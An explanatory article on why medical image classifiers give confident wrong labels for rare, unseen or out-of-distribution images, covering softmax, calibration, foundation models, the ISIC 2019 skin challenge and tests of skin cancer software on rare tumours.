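# Risks of deploying medical image classifiers without out-of-distribution detection

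## What does it mean for a medical image to be out of distribution?

A medical image classifier is a program that labels pictures of part of a patient's body, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a mole, usually with the name of a disease. An image is out of distribution (OOD) for that classifier when it differs from the training images in a way that makes the label unreliable. The difference can be obvious, as when a hospital system sends a hand X-ray to a program built for chests. It can also be something only a specialist would notice, as when a correctly taken chest X-ray shows a disease that was absent from the training data.

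### How a classifier learns, and why its list is closed

Developers build most of these programs by supervised learning. They collect images, ask doctors to label each one, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), represents the training set as pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is one of a set of predefined classes. Training produces a function y = f(x) that assigns any new image to one of those classes. The "distribution" in "out of distribution" is the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images and labels that the training pairs represent.

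*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a full-scale example of this procedure. Google developed the system on 14,021 cases from a teledermatology service, where dermatologists diagnose from photographs that other clinics send in. Between one and 29 dermatologists reviewed each case and ranked the likely diagnoses. The team converted each case's rankings into votes that added up to one and trained a neural network to reproduce them. The trained network's scores also add up to one, across 27 categories: 26 named conditions and "Other" for everything else.

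A closed-set classifier must assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its class scores add up to a fixed total, so some class always scores highest, even if the patient's disease is not on the list. Some chest X-ray programs score each finding separately and can give all of them a low score, but the result then reads as "no finding", which is also wrong for a patient with an unlisted disease. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) states that a model given an image from a new class "has no hope of reaching a correct label". Adding an "Other" category only partly helps, because the network learns what "Other" looks like from the particular leftover cases in its training data.

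Products in clinical use also have such lists. DERM, a skin cancer program from the British company Skin Analytics, had learned to recognise the 11 most common lesions, according to a sponsored 2022 article in Business Reporter, *The AI medical device powering a new era of skin cancer care*. The list may have grown since.

### Who acts on the label

How much harm a wrong label can do depends on how it is used. Much of the software only advises. The US device rules (eCFR) describe detection and diagnosis software that points out fractures, lesions and other findings to a clinician, who makes the decisions and still has to review the whole image. If the software mislabels an unfamiliar disease, the clinician may catch the error.

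Other software sorts the worklist and alerts clinicians when an urgent scan is waiting. US rules do not allow it to remove any case from the reading queue. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these devices, they provide no results from their analysis other than the alert. If the software does not flag an emergency unlike those in its training data, the patient waits for the scan to be read in the usual order.

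A few programs are used without a clinician's review, so a wrong "benign" result can end the urgent investigation. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, in which skin cancer software discharged the cases it classified as benign. After exclusions, it discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes during the available follow-up. The practice is spreading in England. In 2025 NICE, the national body that assesses health technologies, conditionally recommended the skin cancer software DERM for three years. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* permits its use with or without a professional's review of the lesions it classifies as non-cancer. The British Association of Dermatologists disagreed, and The Independent's *New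 AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* quotes its advice that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence. Skin Analytics (2026) has since announced that DERM will go live in all 18 hospital trusts of the NHS South East region from this autumn.

### Unrelated, badly prepared and unseen images

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts out-of-distribution (OOD) images by the stage at which something goes wrong, using a classifier for frontal chest X-rays as its running example.

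- **Unrelated to the task.** Someone submits a hand X-ray.
- **Incorrectly prepared.** The image shows the right part of the body, but taken from the side. Blur, poor contrast and a changed acquisition protocol also belong here.
- **Unseen because of selection bias in the training data.** The image is a correct frontal chest X-ray, and the patient has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which the classifier never met. To create such cases the researchers trained on 10 of the 14 findings in a public chest X-ray collection and held back the other four.

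Most of the later literature instead divides OOD images into near-OOD, which resemble the training data (an unseen disease of the same organ, for example), and far-OOD, which plainly differ from it (the wrong body part, for example). *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) translates one scheme into the other, classing the hand X-ray as far-OOD and the pneumothorax as near-OOD. It calls badly prepared images "covariate-shifted in-distribution", meaning that the diseases are familiar and only the look of the image has changed.

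Researchers use "near-OOD" more loosely than this suggests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), it means disease classes withheld from the same dataset. *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2023), which studied bleeding in head CT scans, uses it for head scans with artefacts or corruptions, with no new disease involved. *MARVEL* (2026) classifies photographs of similar skin cancers as near-OOD because they were taken with a different device. Anyone comparing two "near-OOD" results first has to check which images each one used.

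The term is used loosely partly because researchers disagree about whether badly prepared images count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an image as OOD only if its class is new, arguing that a classifier should be able to handle changes in lighting, style or quality. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends a wider use that includes such changes. It argues that they range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that privacy and practical limits often keep developers from collecting medical training data that covers them all. The case for the wider use is stronger in hospitals, because mislabelling a blurred image can harm a patient even if the classifier was trained to recognise the disease.

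Defining OOD by whether the classifier is reliable on an image avoids some of this disagreement. A blurred X-ray is then OOD for a classifier that blur misleads and in distribution for one that still classifies it reliably. In the first case it is near-OOD, because it still looks much like the training data. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether an image is OOD from the image alone. Hong and colleagues illustrate the range with a classifier trained on chest X-rays to recognise lung opacity. A low-contrast X-ray of a patient with that condition keeps many of the features the classifier relies on and may still get the right label. A CT slice from the same patient shows the same disease, but the classifier's output for it is meaningless.

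### Unseen, rare, or photographed with another machine

An unseen condition has no examples in the training data, while a rare condition has some, but too few for the classifier to learn it reliably. Both terms describe the training data, not the population. Pneumothorax is a routine finding in emergency departments, and it was unseen for the chest classifier only because the researchers had removed it from the training data. But a specialist clinic's archive may hold hundreds of images of a disease that most doctors never see.

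A rare condition may be on the classifier's list of possible diseases, so the classifier can identify it correctly, even if it seldom does. An unseen condition is not on the list, so any disease the classifier names will be wrong.

An image of a familiar disease can also be out of distribution because it comes from a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on one type of brain MRI scan to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition, and withheld every scan of that type from one model of Siemens scanner. When the classifier is tested on the withheld scans, "Alzheimer's" or "normal" is still the right answer, but the change of scanner may cause errors. The same benchmark also includes brain scans with stroke lesions, for which neither answer describes what is wrong with the patient.

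The remedies also differ. Adding images from the new scanner to the training data may fix the scanner problem, but a missing disease needs either a new class with labelled examples or a way to recognise that the case falls outside the existing classes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) says that the right fix depends on the type of shift. It also describes prevalence shift, a change in the mix of diagnoses that is easy to confuse with these other types. A clinic that begins to see twice as many melanomas has a prevalence shift, even if every image is of a familiar kind.

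### Why rare conditions matter together

Any one rare skin disease is a tiny part of a clinic's work, but together the conditions a classifier leaves out can account for many cases. Liu and colleagues mapped the dermatologists' diagnoses to 421 conditions, then kept the 26 most common, each with at least 100 cases in the development data. They grouped the rest as "Other", which made up 22% of the 3,756 cases they used for validation, or roughly 830.

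In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used a subset of these data to study the leftover conditions separately. The subset had 14,427 cases, covering the same 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones, some with only a single case. Based on the counts for the same benchmark in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022), the rare conditions had 3,130 cases in total, or 22% of the dataset. On average, each rare condition had about 16 cases, and each common one had more than 430. The Google team reports that hundreds of rare conditions made up around 20% of test cases. A classifier that could output only the 26 common conditions, with no "Other" class, could therefore be right on at most about four in five cases, even if it never confused two of those conditions.

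The 20% figure comes from one service and may not hold elsewhere. The cases date from 2010 to 2018 and came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Most were referrals, and Liu and colleagues presume that the referring clinicians had found many of them difficult, which could have raised the share of unusual diseases. The cut-off of 100 cases was a choice, and a higher one would have put more cases in "other". That category also included some imprecise labels, such as contact dermatitis of unspecified type, which is not rare. But in medicine, a few diagnoses are usually common and many are uncommon, and the figure gives an idea of how much of the work the uncommon ones can make up.

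### How developers measure performance

Suppose a classifier checks a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs for melanoma, 100 of which show it, and flags every image whose melanoma score passes a threshold.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the classifier detects more melanomas but also produces more false alarms.

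AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any single threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 melanomas and 900 harmless images in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the melanoma has the higher score in 81,000 of them. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate software that detects OOD images, which are then the positive cases.

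Confidence is the score a classifier attaches to its answer, usually its highest class probability. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. If the classifier in the table had attached 90% confidence to each of its 270 flags, it would be badly calibrated, because only 90 of them, a third, were correct. Its sensitivity and specificity would be the same. A confident error is a wrong answer with confidence high enough for someone to act on it.

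These numbers describe the images in the test set, which developers usually draw from the same source as the training data. If none of the 1,000 photographs shows a Merkel cell carcinoma, an uncommon and aggressive skin cancer, we cannot infer from a sensitivity of 90% how the classifier will perform on a patient who has one.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for how unfamiliar an image is and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. A flag indicates only that the classifier's label may be worthless. The software can then withhold the label and pass the case to a clinician.

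## Why does a classifier give a confident answer about a disease it has never seen?

A neural network classifier first computes features, which are numbers that record patterns in the image such as colours, edges and textures. Its last layer then gives each class a raw score, or logit, by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the results. The softmax formula converts these scores into percentages. The classifier can be confident in a wrong answer because the softmax step hides how weak the evidence was, or because the features don't record what makes the new disease different.

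### How softmax produces a percentage

For n classes with raw scores f₁ to fₙ, the confidence in class k is

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

where exp(f) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power f. Suppose a classifier for photographs of skin has three classes: haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels, usually red), ordinary mole and melanoma. A typical haemangioma might produce these numbers:

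| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemangioma | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Mole | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| Melanoma | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |

Now suppose a photograph that barely resembles any of the three classes scores -6, -9 and -10. The confidence in haemangioma is again 93.6%. Every score is ten lower than before, so every exponential shrinks by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels out of the fraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so it discards their overall level, which was the only sign that the image matched none of the classes.

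*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes such a network as modelling p(y | x, y ∈ F), the probability of diagnosis y given the image x and given that the right diagnosis is on the list F. The 93.6% therefore means that the lesion is probably a haemangioma if it is one of the three. Softmax has no term for the chance that the disease is on the list. If that chance were 50%, the probability of haemangioma would be about 47%.

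The level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, can help distinguish familiar scans from those showing unseen diseases. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a network on cross-sectional scans of normal retinas and of eyes with abnormal vessels growing under the retina. They then tested it on scans showing two diseases absent from its training data, diabetic macular oedema (swelling from leaked fluid) and drusen (small deposits). Softmax confidence separated the familiar scans from the unseen diseases with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The same network's highest raw score, taken before softmax, had an AUROC of 0.84.

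The gap was much smaller for microscope images of bowel tissue, where softmax confidence already reached 0.92. The number of classes may be part of the reason. With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the difference between two scores, and an unfamiliar image can easily make that difference large. The tissue classifier had more classes, so an unfamiliar image had more ways to get similar scores for the top classes and therefore a low confidence.

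### Images far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence can rise as images become less like the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

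The proof takes an image x and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing number α. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the image αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every score changes in proportion to α, and the lead of the highest score over the others grows without limit. Softmax converts this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. For example, doubling the scores 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%.

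The theorem applies only to piecewise affine networks, such as those built from ReLU, convolution and pooling layers. It does not cover vision transformers, a newer design that many recent medical models use. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The result holds for almost every direction in the input space. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but the pixel values of a real image lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

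Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks that classified digits or everyday photographs. They fed the networks random noise and increased the scaling factor α until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training data. When they brought the scaled noise back into the valid range for images, at least 98.7% of it still got a confidence above 95%. Ordinary pictures from other collections had a weaker effect. A network for ten kinds of animals and vehicles had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Its confidence should have fallen much further, because every answer about a house number was wrong.

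The same team then trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For the animals-and-vehicles network, this cut the mean confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, but the mean confidence on photographs from a related collection with other categories of objects stayed at 76%. The training did not lower the network's confidence on images that resemble its training data, and an image of a new disease in a familiar organ would also resemble a medical classifier's training data.

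### An unseen disease that shares the features of a known one

A Merkel cell carcinoma, the aggressive skin cancer mentioned earlier, can look like a smooth red bump. The three-class network may need little more than colour to separate haemangiomas from moles and melanomas, which are mostly brown or black. If so, the carcinoma has the features that count as strong evidence for haemangioma in this network, and its raw scores could be 4, 1 and 0, the same as for a typical haemangioma. In this near-OOD case, checking the raw scores instead of the softmax output would not reveal the error.

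*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that training rewards a network for telling its own classes apart, but not for computing features that would only separate those classes from something else. The researchers trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. A standard measure of how far an image's features lie from the training data separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

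A better measure would not fully solve the problem. In a further test with larger networks, the team trained a simple linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, each labeled as one or the other. A real detector would not have such labels for future images. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the difficult collections, because the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart.

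*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network loses information about the properties that every class shares when all its training images are of one type, such as tissue slides. These properties do not help to predict the label, so the training objective does not reward preserving them. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, then shrinks whatever the objective does not protect. One network in the study represented each image as 2,048 feature values. After training on six types of colon tissue, those values varied along the equivalent of only about five independent directions. Five is the smallest number of directions that can hold six equally separated classes.

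It is somewhat unclear how complete the loss is. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang et al., 2025) argues that training on a single type of image discards all information about the image type. Yang and colleagues' 2026 measurements suggest the loss may be only partial. In 38 of 40 comparisons with ordinary training, unfamiliar images still had more energy outside the main class directions than familiar ones did. The signal was faint, and the usual scores gave it little weight.

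The final layer can lose information too. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small weights, which help to separate the known classes, also suppress features that would distinguish known from unknown. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) found a modest effect of this sort in chest X-rays. Detectors for unseen diseases, trained on a small labelled set, had an average AUROC of 0.873 with the features just before the final layer and 0.860 with the final outputs.

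*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes another explanation, Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which holds that networks recognise unknown images mainly by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. If this is right, an unusual sign on the carcinoma will not lower the classifier's confidence as long as the familiar red colour and smooth outline are there.

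Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, mapped how a network grouped photographs of skin lesions. Some malignant lesions from a hospital outside the training data fell deep inside the benign group. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and the network confidently misclassified some of them. These lesions were not necessarily a new disease, but a type of tumour the network had never seen would also fall inside the benign group if it looked benign.

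A classifier can confidently mistake an unseen disease for a known one even when the image lacks the signs a doctor would look for. Chhetri and colleagues gave a clinical expert images of unseen conditions that their network had labelled with high confidence, mixed with correctly labelled images from the same class. The expert, who did not know which were which, picked out the unseen conditions because they lacked the visible signs that the other images shared. The researchers used only a few examples, which they chose for contrast.

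### When each finding has its own yes/no output

Programs that score each finding separately, as many chest X-ray programs do, convert each score f to a probability p with the sigmoid formula, p = 1 / (1 + exp(-f)), which does depend on the level of the score. Scores of -6, -9 and -10 become 0.25%, 0.01% and 0.005%, so an image that matches none of the findings is reported as negative for all of them, just as a healthy patient's image would be.

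Shi and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They trained one network to recognize three common findings and "no disease", using no images of six other diseases. A second network also trained on images of those six diseases, without their names, and learned that the images were not normal. On patients whose only diseases were among those six, the first network was worse at telling diseased from disease-free X-rays, by 0.028 in AUROC. Shi and colleagues conclude that networks tend to report diseases missing from their training data as "no disease". The average difference is small, perhaps because some of the six diseases look enough like the three known findings for the first network to classify them as disease.

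Training labels can make the problem worse. Developers often extract them from radiologists' reports, where a finding may be affirmed, denied or not mentioned. *Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers* (2019) reports an abnormal anatomical finding in 6% of a random sample of 150 chest X-rays that software had labelled normal or without findings. If developers count "not mentioned" as absent, they train the network to answer "no" for some images that do show disease.

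Separate outputs can still give a confident wrong answer when the unseen disease closely resembles a known one. If the Merkel cell carcinoma gets a score of 4 for haemangioma, the sigmoid converts that to 98%.

### Why calibration does not help

Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, give the formal condition for perfect calibration:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

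Here Ŷ is the classifier's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the classifier's confidence. The condition concerns an average over a particular population of images. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 familiar images with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, which satisfies the condition. It then labels one image from each of 50 patients with an unseen disease, also with 90% confidence, and gets them all wrong. Its overall accuracy at that confidence falls only to 86% (900 of 1,050), even though its accuracy for the 50 new patients is zero.

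A closed-set classifier with softmax cannot be calibrated for patients whose disease is not one of its classes. The right confidence for them would be 0%, since none of the classes is correct. But the percentages for the classes have to add up to 100, so with three classes the highest is always at least 33.3%.

Developers commonly correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant T chosen on familiar images. With T = 2, the classifier's confidence on the typical haemangioma in the example drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. Its confidence on the photograph that matched none of the classes drops by the same amount, because the differences between the scores are the same for both images. Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling also cannot remove the effect in their theorem, since dividing by a constant does not stop the gaps between scores from growing.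 Bungert and colleagues treat calibration as separate from preventing confident errors, and note that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many of them.

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee, but it doesn't cover unseen diseases either. It gives a set of diagnoses instead of one, and uses labelled images to make the set large enough to contain the correct diagnosis with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Huang and Razavian explain that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, roughly the assumption that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. An unseen disease breaks that assumption, and it cannot appear in the set because the set contains only diagnoses from the classifier's list.

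### Why rare conditions drift towards common labels

A shortage of training images affects a rare condition's scores in two ways. The first follows from what softmax estimates. Hein and colleagues describe its output as an estimate of the probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two diagnoses are

odds (rare : common) = how much better the image fits the rare one × how frequent the rare one is relative to the common one

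In the Google dermatology data, an average common condition had about 27 times as many cases as an average rare one. Suppose a network is trained on a common harmless lesion and a rare tumour in that ratio, and is then given a photograph that fits the tumour ten times better than the lesion. The odds are 10 to 27, so the network should give the tumour 27% and the lesion 73%. If the lesion had been 1,000 times as common as the tumour in training, the network should give the lesion 99%.

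These percentages are correct for any clinic with the same mix of patients as the training data, so they would pass a calibration test there. At a specialist clinic where the two conditions are equally common, the same photograph should get 91% for the tumour.

A handful of images may also be too few for a classifier to learn the features of the disease. Training reduces the average error over all images, and mistakes on 16 of them barely change an average over thousands. Developers can offset the difference in frequency by giving rare cases more weight, but this adds no examples of how the disease can look. There is little direct evidence from confident errors. Bungert and colleagues found one malignant skin lesion deep inside the benign group that no change of hospital or equipment explained. They suggest that it belonged to an underrepresented subtype or was mislabeled.

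### Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from millions of images, and adapt it to a diagnosis. Huang and Razavian compared such models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Models pretrained on good medical images of the relevant type were mostly better calibrated than general ones, and recalibrating the others did not consistently make them as well calibrated. All of these tests used classes the models had been trained on, so they do not show how the models respond to unseen diseases.

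Yang and colleagues withheld some classes from training in eight narrow image collections. Two contained microscope images of tissue, and the rest were non-medical, such as satellite pictures and photographs of food. They trained ResNet-50, an older standard design, and a small version of DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million images, on the remaining classes. Softmax confidence was equally poor at exposing the withheld classes in both networks, and catching 95% of the withheld images would have meant wrongly flagging 73% of the familiar ones. Adapting DINOv2 to a narrow collection gradually compressed its rich features, as ordinary training had done in ResNet-50.

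Without adaptation, DINOv2 kept its general features, and a distance measure on them caught 95% of plainly foreign images while wrongly flagging only about 1% of familiar ones. Detecting withheld classes from the same collection was harder, and the share of familiar images wrongly flagged rose to 81%. The general features showed the type of image clearly, but not the details that separate one class from another.

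A bigger model may do better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested twelve models, up to the largest DINOv2, on everyday photographs. The features that separate new classes from familiar ones improved very slowly with scale. Even with the largest model, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups had an AUROC below 0.95.

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses, a vision-language model compares an image with written descriptions and chooses the closest, so a user can add "Merkel cell carcinoma" without retraining it. Whether that works depends on what the model has learned about the name, and an image of a disease that nobody has added is still matched to the closest description on the list. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with unseen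 diseases of the same organ. FLAIR, a model specialised for the retina, recognised the conditions on its list very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the list contained only "normal" and diabetic retinopathy, its softmax-based confidence separated these from glaucoma and macular degeneration with an AUROC of 0.54. More detailed descriptions raised that to 0.67, and combining them with additional training on 50 labelled examples per class raised it to 0.74.

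## What happens when diagnostic classifiers meet rare or unseen conditions?

Researchers have tested classifiers on unseen conditions most thoroughly in dermatology, where large public collections of labelled photographs make it easy to leave some diagnoses out of training. In the largest of these tests, algorithms that matched or beat dermatologists on most familiar skin diseases mislabelled nearly all the unfamiliar ones. Most recorded errors are false alarms, in which the classifier calls a harmless condition dangerous. Evidence on false reassurance, in which it calls a dangerous condition harmless, is more limited and comes mainly from small tests of rare tumours.

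### The 2019 skin imaging challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of dermoscopic images, photographs of the skin taken through a magnifying lens that cuts out surface glare. For its 2019 challenge, it released 25,331 training images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight categories: moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump) and vascular lesions such as haemangiomas. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, which the organisers asked entrants to put in a ninth category, "not trained". *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for the 64 teams that entered.

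Unlike the developers of an ordinary product, the entrants knew that unfamiliar conditions were coming and could prepare for them. Even so, the 25 best algorithms put an average of only 11% of the unfamiliar images in the ninth category, about the same as random guessing among nine categories.

For comparison, 18 dermatologists classified some of the test images in batches of 30, each including about five images from the ninth category. The table gives the share of images each group classified correctly.

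| True category | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms did better than the dermatologists on most diseases in the training data and much worse on diseases outside it. In an average batch of 30 images, the best algorithm classified about 19 correctly and the dermatologists about 16, so a hospital that compared only these totals would have preferred the algorithm.

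The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of images classified correctly in each category. The winning entry scored 63.6%, even though it recognised only 1.6% of images in the category for diseases it had not been trained on. Its average for the other eight categories must therefore have been about 71%.

The winning team collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and used them to train a model for the ninth category, meant for images that fit none of the eight known classes. The test images in that category were mostly scars and inflammatory conditions, so the model may have learned what warts and cysts look like without learning to recognise unfamiliar lesions in general. Other teams built models that could reject all eight classes, or measured how evenly the classifier spread its confidence across the eight, but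 neither these methods nor the winning team's worked well.

The dermatologists' 26% is also low, but they judged single photographs without examining or questioning the patient, and they practised on images from the training set, which contained no examples of the ninth category. They would probably recognise a scar more often in a clinic.

### What the algorithms called the unfamiliar lesions

When shown images of conditions they had not been trained on, the 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues divided these conditions, all benign or treatable without cancer surgery, into five groups, and the errors differed considerably between them.

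| True condition | Most common answer | Any of the three cancers | Correctly flagged as "not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variant, such as a patch of darker skin | Melanoma (31%) | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease, such as eczema | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growth | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) | 39% | 11% |
| Infection | Benign keratosis (18%) | 30% | 14% |

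Combalia and colleagues think colour explains much of the pattern. Basal cell carcinomas are usually pink, as are scars, inflamed skin and many benign growths. The same explanation would fit the normal variants, some of which are brown like most melanomas, but the researchers did not test it. Both cases match the mechanism described earlier, in which an unseen condition gets a confident label because it shares features with a known one.

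Doctors who relied on these algorithms to decide on biopsies might have biopsied almost half of these harmless lesions. But the challenge did not measure how often a classifier would label an unseen type of cancer as benign, because the ninth category contained no cancers. The algorithms gave about 27% of the images in this category one of the four benign labels. Those labels were wrong but harmless because the lesions were benign, whereas the same error on a Merkel cell carcinoma could delay treatment.

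Unfamiliar diseases accounted for only part of the algorithms' loss of accuracy. The median entry had a balanced accuracy of 68% on the Vienna images. On the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble everyday clinical work more closely, it fell to 49% even without the ninth category, which covered conditions absent from the training data. Adding that category lowered it to 42%. The second drop looks small because balanced accuracy gives the ninth category only a ninth of the weight. In a clinic, the harm would depend on how many patients have a condition the algorithm wasn't trained on and how serious that condition is.

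### Confidence scores on unseen lesions

A clinician might hope to spot such errors from the classifier's confidence. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested this approach with networks they had trained to tell melanomas from moles. On standard test sets, the networks did as well as dermatologists or better. The team then gave its main network 132 images of actinic keratoses and 1,518 of seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless, often warty growths. The network's training data included neither condition.

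The network was less confident about types of lesion it had not been trained on than about moles. But it was about as confident that these lesions were melanomas as it was about real melanomas, with no statistically significant difference. A dermatologist could not have told from a high melanoma score whether the lesion was a melanoma or one of the types missing from the training data.

The scores were unreliable for familiar diseases too. Young and colleagues calibrated the network by temperature scaling, then tested it on 101 moles and melanomas from consecutive referrals to a teledermatology service for US veterans. Based on its performance on the calibration images, the network should have been right 90.7% of the time, but it was right 77.2% of the time. None of the patients had an unseen disease, so the shortfall must have come from other differences, such as the quality of the photographs.

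Clinic staff had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once during the same visit. For 24 of these (30%), the network's classification changed between photographs at the threshold the researchers had chosen to match dermatologists' sensitivity. Rotating or flipping an image, or adjusting its brightness or contrast, also caused the network to misclassify 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set, even though it had been trained on images altered in the same ways. If a clinic referred every case below a certain confidence, the decision to refer would therefore sometimes depend on which photograph the nurse uploaded.

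The team also trained networks with the gambler's loss, a method that lets a network abstain from classifying a case. These networks abstained on the two unseen conditions no more often than on melanomas, and overall they were no better than the ordinary networks at setting aside the cases they would get wrong. This is probably because they were trained only on moles and melanomas, so they learned which of those were difficult to classify but nothing about other diseases.

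Young and colleagues expected networks with more than two classes to have similar weaknesses, but did not test any. Most of their patients were older and white. Their networks are also several years old, although the retinal network that Chhetri and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar problem.

### Rare cancers rated as low-risk

Lloyd Steele of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues studied false reassurance by testing a skin cancer app on Merkel cell carcinoma and amelanotic melanoma (a melanoma with little or no pigment), two dangerous cancers that lack the usual warning colours. According to Medical Xpress' *Skin cancer app fails to identify rare, aggressive cancers* (2021), the app was available directly to consumers in Europe as a certified medical device. The team presented the work at a dermatology congress in 2021.

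esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* gives the results, from which the counts in this table follow. The benign images showed seborrhoeic keratoses and haemangiomas.

| Lesion | Images | Rated high-risk | Rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell carcinoma | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Amelanotic melanoma | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| Benign lesion | 53 | 33 | 20 |

The app rated 18% of the Merkel cell carcinomas as low-risk. It caught the other 82% largely because it rated most lesions as high-risk, including 62% of the benign ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 lesions that people check are cancers and the app performs as it did in this test. A high-risk rating would raise the chance of cancer from 10% to about 12%, and a low-risk rating would lower it to about 6%. Neither rating would help much in deciding whether to see a doctor.

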